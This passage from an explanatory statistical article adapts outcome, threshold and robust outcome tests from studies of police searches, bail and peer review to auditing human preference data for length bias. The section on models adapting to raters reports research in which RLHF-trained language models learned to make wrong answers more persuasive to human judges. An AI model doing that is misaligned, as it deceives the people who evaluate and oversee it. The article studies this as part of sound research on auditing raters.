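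Because the neutral threshold is known to be 0.5, these limits are sometimes enough to show bias. The raters in the right-hand column chose the shorter response 380 times and were wrong in more than half of those choices. Raters with accurate estimates and a threshold of 0.5 could not be wrong that often, so these raters must hold long responses to a stricter standard. Usually, though, the limits are too wide to show whether raters are biased. In the left-hand column they include 0.5, so those raters may have a neutral threshold even though their errors mostly favour length. Better short responses might just be harder to recognise. In the worked example with t = 0.4, the limits are 0.2 and 0.7, so they fail to detect a real bias.

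### Police searches in North Carolina

Inframarginality would matter less if it were rare in practice. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel looked for it in police records. They obtained data on 9.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. State patrol officers made almost half of these stops but rarely searched anyone, so the researchers analyzed only the 4.5 million stops made by the 100 largest local departments. Officers searched 4.1% of the drivers in these stops and found contraband in 29% of the searches.

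The researchers compared groups' search rates and then their hit rates, the share of searches that turned up contraband. For searches, a low hit rate is the warning sign, because it suggests that officers search a group too readily. The researchers also estimated each group's search threshold with a statistical model called the threshold test.

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
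|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For Hispanic drivers, every comparison with white drivers points to discrimination. For Asian drivers, the outcome test is probably misleading. Their hit rate is six percentage points below white drivers', but officers searched them about half as often, and the ranges for the two groups' estimated thresholds overlap. For Black drivers, the hit rate and the estimated threshold are both lower than for white drivers, but the outcome test makes the gap look small. Their hit rate is only three percentage points lower, while their estimated threshold is less than half as high.

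The outcome test goes wrong most clearly in Raleigh, whose police department recorded the second-most stops in the data. Officers there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. Under the outcome test, this means that officers discriminated against white drivers. But the estimated thresholds, 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, imply that they discriminated against Black drivers.

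Simoiu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing what looked like contraband. These searches succeed 52% of the time. They are clear cases that any officer would search, so they raise the average hit rate for Black drivers without showing how officers treat doubtful cases.

The evidence that the outcome test misled in Raleigh is indirect, because nobody observed the officers' thresholds and the estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of each group's distribution. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure which test is right there, though they note that earlier research on traffic stops makes substantial bias against white drivers unlikely. The example is still a reason for caution when an outcome test finds no bias. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities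 in police stops* (2017) reports that searches in nine US states found contraband on 28% of both Black and white drivers, compared with 22% of Hispanic drivers. Under the outcome test, the equal rates suggest no bias against Black drivers, but officers who applied a lower threshold to Black drivers could also have produced them.

Checking the outcome test against search rates helps only some of the time. In 57 of the 100 North Carolina departments, both comparisons suggested discrimination against Black drivers, and in 42 they conflicted. Even when the two agree, they can be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues construct two hypothetical cities in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both comparisons suggest discrimination against red drivers. That is correct in one city, where officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is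 at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. In the other city, the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so officers are discriminating against blue drivers.

### When drivers adapt to the police

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, gave a theoretical reason to trust the outcome test anyway. Drivers who expect police to search them have a reason to stop carrying contraband. If they respond strongly enough, no clear cases remain to distort the average.

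In their model, officers try to make as many finds as possible, minus a cost for each search. Write t for that cost as a fraction of the value of a find. Officers gain from searching a type of driver if more than a share t of that type carries contraband, and lose if fewer do. A driver who carries contraband gains u if no officer searches the car and loses j if one does. Suppose more than a share t of some type were carrying. Officers would search every one of them, and carrying would stop paying. If less than a share t were carrying, officers would leave that type alone and more of its drivers would start. The balance point is where exactly a share t of each type carries contraband and officers search that type with probability

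u / (u + j)

Suppose one type of driver gains 1 from carrying undetected and loses 9 if searched, while another gains 2 and loses 8. Officers search 10% of the first type and 20% of the second, but both types carry contraband equally often. Unequal search rates can therefore arise without prejudice. The model represents prejudice as a lower cost of searching one race, which leads to a lower hit rate for that race. Becker's test works in this model because every type ends up at the threshold, so the average hit rate equals the marginal one.

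In the 1999 working paper that preceded the article, Knowles and colleagues applied the test to nearly 1,600 searches by state police on Interstate 95 in Maryland. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched. Officers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers and 32% of the white drivers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that the data were consistent with police who had no prejudice against Black drivers and only wanted to find drugs. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which by the same reasoning suggests prejudice against them.

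Knowles and colleagues note that if officers are unprejudiced, the model predicts equal hit rates across groups defined by any characteristic officers use in deciding whom to search, not just race. The Maryland data were consistent with this prediction for men and women, with hit rates of 32% and 36%, although only 117 of the drivers searched were women. The North Carolina data fit the prediction poorly. If drivers had adjusted as the model requires, searches prompted by visible contraband would succeed about as often as other searches, but they succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 29% for searches overall.

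Critics also doubt the model's assumptions. According to Simoiu and colleagues, the criminologists Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer objected that it requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Knowles and colleagues note in a footnote that a few officers on a long highway might be too busy to deter everyone, so some types of driver would always carry contraband. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a paper also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, added this possibility to the model by allowing for offenders whom police never observe and for two levels of offence. They showed that, with those changes, the Maryland data are as consistent with prejudice against Black men as with no prejudice.

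Persico and Todd also extended the original model in a later paper, *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*. They showed that the test can still apply when officers differ in their prejudices and drivers differ in what they gain from crime. This answers the objection that the model treats everyone within a group alike, but it does not explain hit rates that differ as widely as those in North Carolina. Drivers may well respond to policing, but there is little reason to think they respond so precisely that clear cases disappear.

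### When a model adapts to its raters

Training also adapts a language model to the people who judge it, especially if developers collect raters' choices on its new responses and train it again. If this pushed every kind of response to the raters' threshold, averages in preference data could be trusted for the reason Knowles and colleagues gave.

The resemblance is weak because the incentives differ. Drivers in the police model stop carrying contraband because a search reveals it. A rater's choice reveals nothing about which response was better, so a wrong answer that persuades the rater earns the same reward as a right one. Officers in the model also redirect their searches when they stop finding contraband, while raters rarely learn that they were wrong, so they have little reason to adjust.

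Drivers in the police model also adjust their behavior until officers are indifferent about searching them. A reward model's score, however, keeps rising as a response becomes more appealing, so training continues to reward improvement after a response is just good enough to win, and it tends to create clear cases rather than remove them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to decide within a few minutes whether each output was correct. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. People also became more confident in these mistaken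 judgments. If training had moved wrong answers only as far as the threshold for acceptance, people should have been unsure about them.

The experiment covered one round of training on fairly small models, and the people who judged the outputs had not supplied the training data, so it does not show what many rounds would do. But the change it found is nothing like the adjustment that would make the outcome test valid. It is closer to the behavior of drivers in another extension of Persico and Todd's model, who can alter their appearance to avoid a search. Even then, searching a well-disguised car reveals whatever is in it.

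This kind of adaptation also makes outcome rates hard to compare over time. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, and raters approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the approved answers are right. After training, the model still gets 50 right and raters still approve 40 of those, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and raters approve 30 of them. The share of approved answers that are right falls to 57%. The raters seem to have become more lenient, although they may still require the same *apparent* chance of being correct before they approve an answer. If the model persuades people mainly by writing longer arguments, the decline in accuracy will be concentrated in long approved answers and will look like a growing preference for length.

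### The missing study

There seems to be no published outcome test on preference data used for training. Searches of arXiv, where most research of this kind appears, find none, though a study could exist elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the data lack the outcome, which is whether the chosen response was really better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not include it in their list of what the available datasets usually contain: the request, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater.

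Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *JudgmentBench*. They had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to compare them in pairs. The lawyers chose the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time. The better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers had some of the lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the length difference reversed. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points, is associated with length. They caution that this need not be bias, since careful legal work often takes more words.

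Yang and colleagues start from the better document and measure how often lawyers chose it. An outcome test would instead group the pairs by whether the lawyer chose the longer or the shorter document, then measure how often the chosen document was better in each group. The data are public, so someone could run this test, but inframarginality would complicate the result. In the original pairs the longer document was usually better, so even a neutral lawyer would tend to be right more often when choosing it.

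Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, adapted Becker's test to check whether two LinkedIn recommendation algorithms treated men and women differently. They separated bias in the algorithm from bias in the people using the site. An algorithm is easier to test in one respect, because it records a score for every candidate, while an auditor cannot observe a rater's estimate of m. An auditor can also read a reward model's scores directly, but testing the reward model would not show how the raters behaved.

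*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks for biased labels without using outcomes. It estimates how much each training label affects a reward model, and uses the estimates to find labels that favour length or sycophancy. The researchers tested the method by flipping some labels, so they knew which ones were biased. The method could help find suspicious labels in a large dataset, but it does not measure the threshold behind the choices.

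Unlike most preference data, the experiment by Wen and colleagues includes an independent record of whether each output was correct, although people judged the outputs one at a time rather than comparing them. An analyst could divide the approved answers into those with longer and shorter arguments and compare how often each group was right. Because people judged outputs from before and after training, the analyst could also check whether training changed the difference in accuracy.

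## Tests that do not need the marginal case

An outcome test can mislead because the average over approved cases includes clear cases as well as marginal ones. Analysts rarely know which cases were marginal, but they can estimate the threshold with a statistical model of how cases are spread above and below it. Alternatively, they can compare both decision rates and outcome rates, and draw a conclusion about the threshold only when the two comparisons agree.

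### Estimating the threshold with a model

The North Carolina search thresholds given earlier, such as 15% for white drivers and 7% for Black drivers, came from the threshold test. Simoiu and colleagues introduced this test in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Their model of a traffic stop has three steps.

1. The officer looks over the driver and the car and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband. Among drivers of one race stopped by one department, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine the curve: its mean, and a "total count" that is higher when drivers' probabilities bunch more tightly around the mean.
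2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The model predicts a search rate and a hit rate for each race in each department. These are the decision rate and outcome rate defined earlier for loans, with p in place of R. Police records contain both rates, so the analyst infers the means, total counts and thresholds that would produce them.

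Each combination of race and department has three unknowns but only two observed rates, so four racial groups and 100 departments make 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns to 606 by assuming that each distribution combines a part that depends on race with a part that depends on the department. Under this assumption, if Black drivers' mean is higher than white drivers' in one department, it must be higher by the same amount in log-odds in every department. The model also pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards the average for the rest.

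### Why the assumed shape matters

Simoiu and colleagues' two hypothetical cities, described earlier, had identical search and hit rates but opposite patterns of discrimination. Red drivers faced a threshold of 30% in both cities, but the blue drivers differed. Their two possible distributions are below.

| Blue drivers | Mean chance of contraband | Total count | Threshold | Search rate | Hit rate |
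|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly bunched | 39% | 26.5 | 35% | 64% | 44% |
| Widely spread | 34% | 6.2 | 25% | 64% | 44% |

An analyst who sees only the 64% and the 44% can't tell whether officers were more or less willing to search blue drivers than red ones. The answer depends on how widely blue drivers' probabilities are spread, which nobody observes. Gaebler and Goel therefore object that the data alone do not determine the threshold test's estimates.

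Simoiu and colleagues ran several checks on their North Carolina results. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the estimated thresholds differed only slightly, as expected. The racial gaps remained when they counted only searches that officers justified by probable cause, although the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The fitted model also closely reproduced the observed search and hit rates. These checks make some explanations less likely, such as differences in the legal grounds for searches, but they do not establish the shapes of the distributions, because other shapes could fit equally well.

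Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found a sign that the estimated shapes of the risk distributions can be unstable. They fitted the threshold test separately to daylight and dark stops made by New York police around sunset. Darkness makes it harder for an officer to see a pedestrian's race, but it should not abruptly change how likely people of each race are to carry contraband. Yet the two fits produced very different risk distributions for the same racial group.

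Yuan and Ye's remedy is to force the distribution to stay the same and forbid the threshold from rising after dark. In simulations, this version found more of the truly biased precincts but estimated the thresholds less accurately. They generated the simulated data to satisfy both constraints, so the simulations do not show how the method performs when a constraint is wrong.

### The threshold test on pairs

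A variant of the threshold test carries over well to preference data. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) replaced the beta distribution with one that computers can handle about 100 times faster. The speed matters because each analysis involves dozens of runs. They ran the test nearly 100 times on New York police stops in less than a day, which would have taken about two months with the older method.

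Their distribution starts from a signal. For a pair with one longer and one shorter response, let x be the rater's overall impression of how much better the longer one is. In pairs where the shorter response is actually better, x follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Where the longer one is better, the curve has the same width but its mean is δ, so a larger δ means that raters can more easily tell the two situations apart. If the longer response is better in a share φ of all pairs, the chance that it is better given the impression x is

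m = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) · e^(−δx + δ²/2))

The rater chooses the longer response when x is above some cutoff, and the threshold t is the value of m at that cutoff.

Graded pairs give the analyst one more measurement than police searches do, because a grader can check every choice, whichever response the rater picked. The analyst can measure how often the longer response is better, how often raters choose it when it is better, and how often they choose it when it isn't. With these three measurements, the analyst can solve for the model's three unknowns, φ, δ and the cutoff, without using data from other groups of raters.

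One set of the invented raters from earlier passed over the better response 20% of the time, whether it was the longer or the shorter one. The longer response was better in 70% of their pairs. On a standard normal curve, 20% of cases lie above 0.84, so the cutoff is 0.84. For 80% of the other curve to lie above the same cutoff, δ must be 1.68. The two curves are equally high at the cutoff, so the impression there favours neither response and m is 70%. The table gives the same calculation for all three sets of raters, each of which chose the longer response in 620 of 1,000 pairs.

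| | More errors favour length | Errors equally likely either way | More errors favour brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer response is better | 500 | 700 | 800 |
| Estimate of t, assuming normal curves | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Possible values of t for any shape | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.97 |

The estimate for the middle column indicates a bias against longer responses, even though those raters' errors don't favor either length. When length is the only clue, the longer response is better 70% of the time, so a neutral rater would choose it, but these raters treat such pairs as a toss-up. With the same ability to judge pairs and a threshold of 0.5, they would choose the longer response in 75% of pairs instead of 62%, and they would be right 83% of the time instead of 80%.

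That conclusion depends on the assumption of normal curves. Suppose instead that 62% of pairs look about 90% likely to favour the longer response and the other 38% look about 37% likely to. Neutral raters, with a threshold of 0.5, would then produce the same counts. A reported threshold of 0.70 would therefore reflect the assumption as much as the data.

### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel propose a robust outcome test that requires weaker assumptions about the shapes of the groups' risk distributions. For loans, the test indicates discrimination against a group only if the bank lends to that group less often *and* the group's borrowers repay more often. The tradeoff is that the test is inconclusive when only one of these is true.

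To state their result, call the groups 0 and 1 and their thresholds t₀ and t₁. Write R for an applicant's chance of repaying, as before, and f₀(r) and f₁(r) for the densities of R in the two groups, which give how common each value r is. The distributions have the *monotone likelihood ratio property* if the ratio

f₁(r) / f₀(r)

never falls as r increases, or never rises. In other words, moving from the worst applicants to the best, group 1 becomes steadily more common relative to group 0, or steadily less common. The proposition is that if the distributions have this property, and if

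- the bank approves a smaller share of group 1's applicants than of group 0's, and
- group 1's borrowers repay more often than group 0's,

then t₁ is higher than t₀.

The proof relies mainly on two consequences of this property. Call the group whose applicants are more likely to repay on average the stronger group. Because the stronger group becomes steadily more common relative to the other group as r rises, at least as large a share of its applicants lies above any cutoff. The same pattern holds among only the applicants above the cutoff, so those from the stronger group also have at least as high an average chance of repaying.

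In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel prove the proposition by contradiction. They assume that t₁ ≤ t₀ and show that the two signs then can't appear together.

1. Suppose group 1 is the stronger group. If both groups faced the threshold t₀, the bank would approve at least as large a share of group 1. Group 1's actual threshold is the same or lower, which can only add approvals. So the bank does not approve group 1 less often.
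2. Suppose group 0 is the stronger group. If both groups faced the threshold t₀, group 0's borrowers would repay at least as often as group 1's. Lowering group 1's threshold can only add riskier borrowers and reduce its repayment rate. So group 1's borrowers do not repay more often.

In either case at least one sign is missing. If both are present, t₁ must be higher than t₀.

The proof also shows why neither comparison is enough alone. Approval rates are reliable in the first case and repayment rates in the second, but an analyst who doesn't know which group is stronger can't tell which comparison to trust.

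The property is easy to check for beta distributions, whose curves have the form r^(a−1)(1 − r)^(b−1), multiplied by a constant. Two such curves have the property unless one has both the larger a and the larger b, so curves with the same total count, a + b, always have it. In the hypothetical cities, the two groups' distributions had the property where blue drivers' probabilities were tightly bunched. They lacked it where those probabilities were widely spread, which is why both comparisons could point the wrong way there.

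### Simulations and the California stops

Real distributions never have the property exactly, so Gaebler and Goel looked at how far they depart from it. They estimated individual risks for applicants to an online lender, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by New York police and law school students. They compared Black and white people, and Hispanic and white people, across ten levels of risk. In every comparison, the racial mix changed fairly steadily as risk rose, with moderate departures.

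They then used these estimated distributions to simulate decisions under many combinations of thresholds for each pair of groups. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it indicated discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group. The standard outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favoured.

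These results are encouraging, but the risk estimates are imperfect. The lending model, for example, was trained only on data from people who had received loans. Officers and lenders also see information that the records omit. The true distributions could therefore depart further from the property than the estimated ones do.

The robust test is also often inconclusive when one group is much stronger than the other, because the stronger group tends to have both more approvals and better outcomes even if it faces a somewhat higher threshold. In the simulations, law school admissions had the largest differences between groups and produced many inconclusive results.

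Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to police searches in California in 2022. From more than 4.5 million stops by 536 agencies, they excluded encounters that the person had agreed to, stops connected with schools, and stops of people whom officers knew to be wanted or under supervision such as parole. They kept only agencies that had stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people, which left about 2.8 million stops by 56 agencies. For searches, the signs of discrimination are a *higher* search rate and a *lower* success rate.

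The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all its other results were inconclusive. The standard outcome test, comparing Black and white people, indicated discrimination against white people in about a third of the agencies.

Gaebler and Goel find that last result implausible, because a large body of research on police stops points the other way. This is a reasonable argument against the standard test but weaker evidence for the robust one, since a test can agree with earlier research and still be wrong. They could not check the monotone likelihood ratio property in the California data, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They rely instead on the New York stops, where the property held approximately. The counts of 33 and 32 do not measure the size of the differences in threshold,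 since the test gives only a direction.

### Long and short responses as mirror images

Pairwise comparisons give the robust test a simpler form. Suppose f(m) describes how common each value of m is, where m is again the chance that the longer response is better. The shorter response in the same pair has a chance of 1 − m, so the distribution for shorter responses is the mirror image, f(1 − m). The monotone likelihood ratio property then requires that

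f(m) / f(1 − m)

either never falls or never rises as m increases.

Every beta distribution passes. If f(m) is proportional to m^(a−1)(1 − m)^(b−1), then f(1 − m) is proportional to (1 − m)^(a−1)m^(b−1), and the ratio is

f(m) / f(1 − m) = (m / (1 − m))^(a − b)

This ratio rises throughout if a is larger than b, falls throughout if a is smaller, and stays at 1 if they are equal. For loans, the analyst has to assume that two separate distributions are suitably related. For pairs, both distributions come from the same curve, and reflecting a beta curve swaps a and b without changing their total. The distribution built from two normal curves of equal width also meets this condition.

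The test needs only three numbers: how often the longer response wins, how often raters are right when they choose it, and how often they are right when they choose the shorter one. If the longer response wins more than half the time but raters are right less often when they choose it, t is below 0.5 and the raters favour length. If the longer response wins less than half the time and raters are right more often when they choose it, they favour brevity. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

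In the invented set where raters' errors mostly favour length, raters choose the longer response 62% of the time. They are right 60% of the time when they choose the longer response and 66% of the time when they choose the shorter one. The robust test therefore indicates a bias towards length, which the limits on t (0.34 to 0.60) could not establish.

To allow for chance, Gaebler and Goel suggest calculating a one-sided p-value for each comparison and using the larger. Here the win rate is far from 50%, so the larger p-value comes from the accuracy comparison. It is about 0.03, below the usual 5% threshold.

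The test is inconclusive for the other two sets of raters, because they choose the longer response more often and are also right more often when they choose it. The limits place the threshold for one of those sets above 0.5, so that set is clearly biased. Both methods use the same graded pairs, so an analyst can run both.

Real raters do not have a sharp threshold, and the same person may judge a close pair differently on another day. The result still holds if the chance of a yes rises gradually, such as along a logistic curve, as long as the curve is equally steep for both groups. Pairwise comparisons meet this requirement automatically, because choosing the longer response means rejecting the shorter one, so a single curve describes both.

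### When one kind of response is easier to judge

The robust test can indicate discrimination where none exists. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a bank applies a 50% threshold to everyone. It approves 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. Because the second group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the test wrongly indicates discrimination against it. The rates differ this way because the bank can more easily tell good risks from bad ones in the second group, so more of that group's applicants are clear refusals and those it approves are safer.

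A small change to the earlier invented example of mathematics and history answers produces the same failure with simpler numbers. The raters and their 50% threshold stay the same, but only 40% of mathematics answers now look likely to be correct, instead of half.

| | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|
| How the answers look | 40% look 90% likely to be correct, 60% look 10% likely | 50% look 60% likely to be correct, 50% look 40% likely |
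| Answers approved | 40% | 50% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 90% | 60% |

The raters are no stricter with mathematics than with history, but the robust test indicates that they are, because mathematics answers win approval less often and are correct more often when approved. From the bottom of the scale to the top, mathematics answers are first more common than history answers, then less common, then more common again, which violates the monotone likelihood ratio property.

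A test that compares how often raters' choices are right can find bias in neutral raters, even when each rater sees both responses at once. Suppose the longer response looks 90% likely to be better in 40% of pairs and 40% likely in the rest. Neutral raters choose the longer response in the first group, where they are right 90% of the time, and the shorter response in the second, where they are right 60% of the time. Because their choices of the shorter response are right less often, the test would wrongly indicate that they favour brevity.

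Something like this could happen with worked solutions. Raters may easily recognise that a long solution is correct when it sets out each step, but be unsure about a short one that states only the result, even when it is right. No beta distribution has this shape, so the mirror-image calculation is reassuring only if a beta distribution describes the pairs.

An analyst who suspects this problem could try to estimate m for each pair, perhaps from the text and a large set of grades, and check the ratio directly. But Gaebler and Goel note that anyone who can estimate risk accurately may do better with another method, such as the risk-adjusted regression described earlier. Their test is most useful when an analyst has little data beyond the rates, but its main assumption is also hardest to check then.

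### Borderline papers at a machine-learning conference

The closest worked example for an audit of preference data comes from peer review. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studies ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews and rejected papers public. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair then decides whether to accept it. Area chairs have the most discretion when scores are middling, so the study focuses on papers whose average score was close to the level at which half are accepted. Of the 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025, chairs accepted 4,922 and rejected 5,494.

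The researchers examined three groups that chairs might treat more strictly: papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution, papers from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and papers with at least one author whose name suggested a woman. For each group, they asked whether chairs accepted its papers less often than other papers with the same reviewer scores, and whether its papers later did better.

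They measured later success in five ways: citations, an index of how far a paper displaced earlier work, two measures of novelty and, for rejected papers, the standing of the venue that eventually published them. If chairs hold a group to a higher standard, its accepted papers should do better than other accepted papers, because only the stronger ones were accepted. Its rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers, because a stricter chair turns away some good work. With three groups, four outcomes for accepted papers and five for rejected ones, they had 27 tests, all of which they specified in advance.

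Among papers with the same scores, chairs accepted those without a top-25 author slightly less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. These gaps could be due to chance, because gaps of this size often appeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the prestige labels within each year. In a new set of 5,486 borderline papers from 2026, the gap was 2.8 percentage points, which would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

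Later outcomes gave no evidence that a higher bar had caused the gap. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations. The researchers ran 27 tests, and after they corrected for multiple comparisons, no outcome agreed with a gap in acceptance rates.

In the comparison between countries, accepted papers from outside the Western group received slightly more citations than others with the same scores, which would count as discrimination against them under a standard outcome test. But chairs had accepted papers from outside the group at least as often as others, so the robust test does not support that conclusion.

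Ibrahim and colleagues stress that their null result does not show the chairs were unbiased. The robust test can provide evidence of a higher bar, but an inconclusive result is not evidence that the bars were equal. Citations also depend partly on an author's fame and connections, so papers from less prestigious institutions could have faced a higher bar, and been better as a result, yet still attracted fewer citations. The researchers adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but this may not fully remove the effect of fame and connections.

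The gap in acceptance rates was larger when chairs could have learned who wrote a paper. Authors submit anonymously, but many post their papers online under their own names before the decision. Papers without a top-25 author faced a gap of 3.4 points if they had been posted this way and 0.2 points if they had not. Chairs may therefore have used an author's institution as a clue to quality. Outcome tests can miss this if the clue is accurate, even though anonymous review exists to prevent it. The evidence is only suggestive, because authors choose whether to post and nobody knows whether the chairs saw the posted versions.

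The researchers could trace only about 70% of rejected papers to a later record, so the true citation gap between rejected papers from less and more prestigious institutions could favor either group, depending on what happened to the rest. Ten of the 27 tests, including both citation tests for gender, produced no usable margin of error, so the result for gender is inconclusive. The study also does not cover bias at earlier stages, such as in the reviewers' own scores.

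The audit also differs from Gaebler and Goel's proposition, which compares raw decision rates and uses the outcome that the decision-maker cares about. The audit adjusts for reviewer scores and uses stand-ins for quality, so Ibrahim and colleagues describe their design as inspired by the robust test. To check the monotone likelihood ratio property, they compared how widely reviewer scores varied within each group and found almost no difference. This is only modestly reassuring, because a chair who reads the paper and the discussion may still find one group's papers easier to judge.

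An audit of preference data could follow the same plan by specifying the outcomes in advance, concentrating on close pairs, and examining rejected responses as well as chosen ones. It would avoid two of the problems that Ibrahim and colleagues faced. First, no rejected responses would be missing. Second, acceptance at a leading conference can itself bring a paper citations, but graders can't be swayed by a rater's choice if they don't know what it was.

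## Random assignment of raters and the marginal outcome test

The tests described so far infer a threshold from averages that mix marginal cases with clear ones. An analyst can get closer to the marginal cases when cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. If one bail judge would release a defendant whom a slightly stricter judge would detain, that defendant is close to the threshold for both. Two judges never rule on the same defendant's bail, but if a court assigns defendants at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people. Differences between the judges' results then come from the defendants they would disagree about.

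### Two judges

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants to each of two judges, one stricter than the other. Some of the defendants the judges release commit new offences before trial, and the police rearrest them.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants released | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Rearrests among them | 72 | 102 | 30 |
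| Black defendants released | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Rearrests among them | 90 | 110 | 20 |

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release and 100 more white defendants, those 100 people account for the 30 extra rearrests, a rate of 30%. The rate for the 100 extra Black defendants is 20%. The judges accept more risk from white defendants, so they hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. An ordinary outcome test would suggest that the judges are stricter with white defendants, because released Black defendants have the higher average rearrest rate under both judges (15% against 12% for the strict judge, and 16% against 15% for the lenient one).

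Write D for the share of a judge's defendants whom the judge releases, and Y for the share whom the judge releases and the police rearrest. The calculation for each race is

marginal rearrest rate = (Y_lenient − Y_strict) / (D_lenient − D_strict)

A *marginal outcome test* compares this rate across groups. With only two judges, the extra defendants fall between the two thresholds, so some inframarginality remains. The inframarginality shrinks when there are many judges whose release rates are close together.

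### The bail study

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied this idea to about 256,000 cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. Philadelphia's seven bail judges rotated through shifts, and 170 Miami judges took turns at weekend hearings, so the judge a defendant faced depended mostly on timing. They compared cases heard in the same court at similar times, and confirmed that strict and lenient judges had received similar defendants. They measured each judge's leniency from that judge's other cases that year, separately for white and Black defendants.

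They estimated a rearrest rate of 23.6% for marginal white defendants and 1.4% for marginal Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points (p = 0.027). A second method, which gives every judge equal weight but needs more assumptions, put the gap at 23.1 points (p = 0.048). The estimates are imprecise, and the first p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 42 points. Simple averages again suggested the opposite, since the rearrest rate was 1.9 points higher for released Black defendants than for released white defendants.

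Arnold and colleagues concluded that the judges were biased against Black defendants, and that accurate predictions of risk could not fully explain the racial disparities in bail. The evidence comes mainly from Miami, where the gap was 25.1 points. Philadelphia showed no statistically significant gap, but it had only seven judges, so inframarginality could have distorted that estimate by up to 16.4 points. In the combined data, it could have distorted the gap by at most 1.1 points.

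### Two raters

The two courts in the bail study assigned cases almost at random to balance caseloads. A labelling company can assign pairs to raters entirely at random. Suppose two raters each judge 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the same pool. Every pair has a longer and a shorter response, the raters are told to pick the more accurate one, and experts later grade the pairs.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Difference |
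|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 550 | 650 | 100 |
| Longer response chosen and more accurate | 440 | 480 | 40 |

Rater B's extra 100 choices of the longer response were right 40% of the time. As before, a rater picks the longer response when m, the chance that it is better, is at least the rater's threshold t. The pairs on which the raters would disagree have values of m between B's threshold and A's, so B's threshold is at most 0.40 and A's is at least 0.40. B therefore favours length, while A may be neutral. The earlier limits, which use each rater's averages, show only that B's threshold is at most 0.74.

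The bail study had to compare two races, but with pairs the analyst can compare the marginal rate directly with the neutral 50%.

The estimate is very noisy because it divides by the small difference between the two raters. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs, the 95% range around an estimate of 40% runs from about 7% to 73%. Narrowing that range to ten points either side would take about 11,000 pairs per rater.

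Unlike a court, a labelling company has the much cheaper option of giving both raters the same pairs. In this example, the raters would disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs. Experts could grade only those 100 to estimate the marginal rate to within about ten percentage points.

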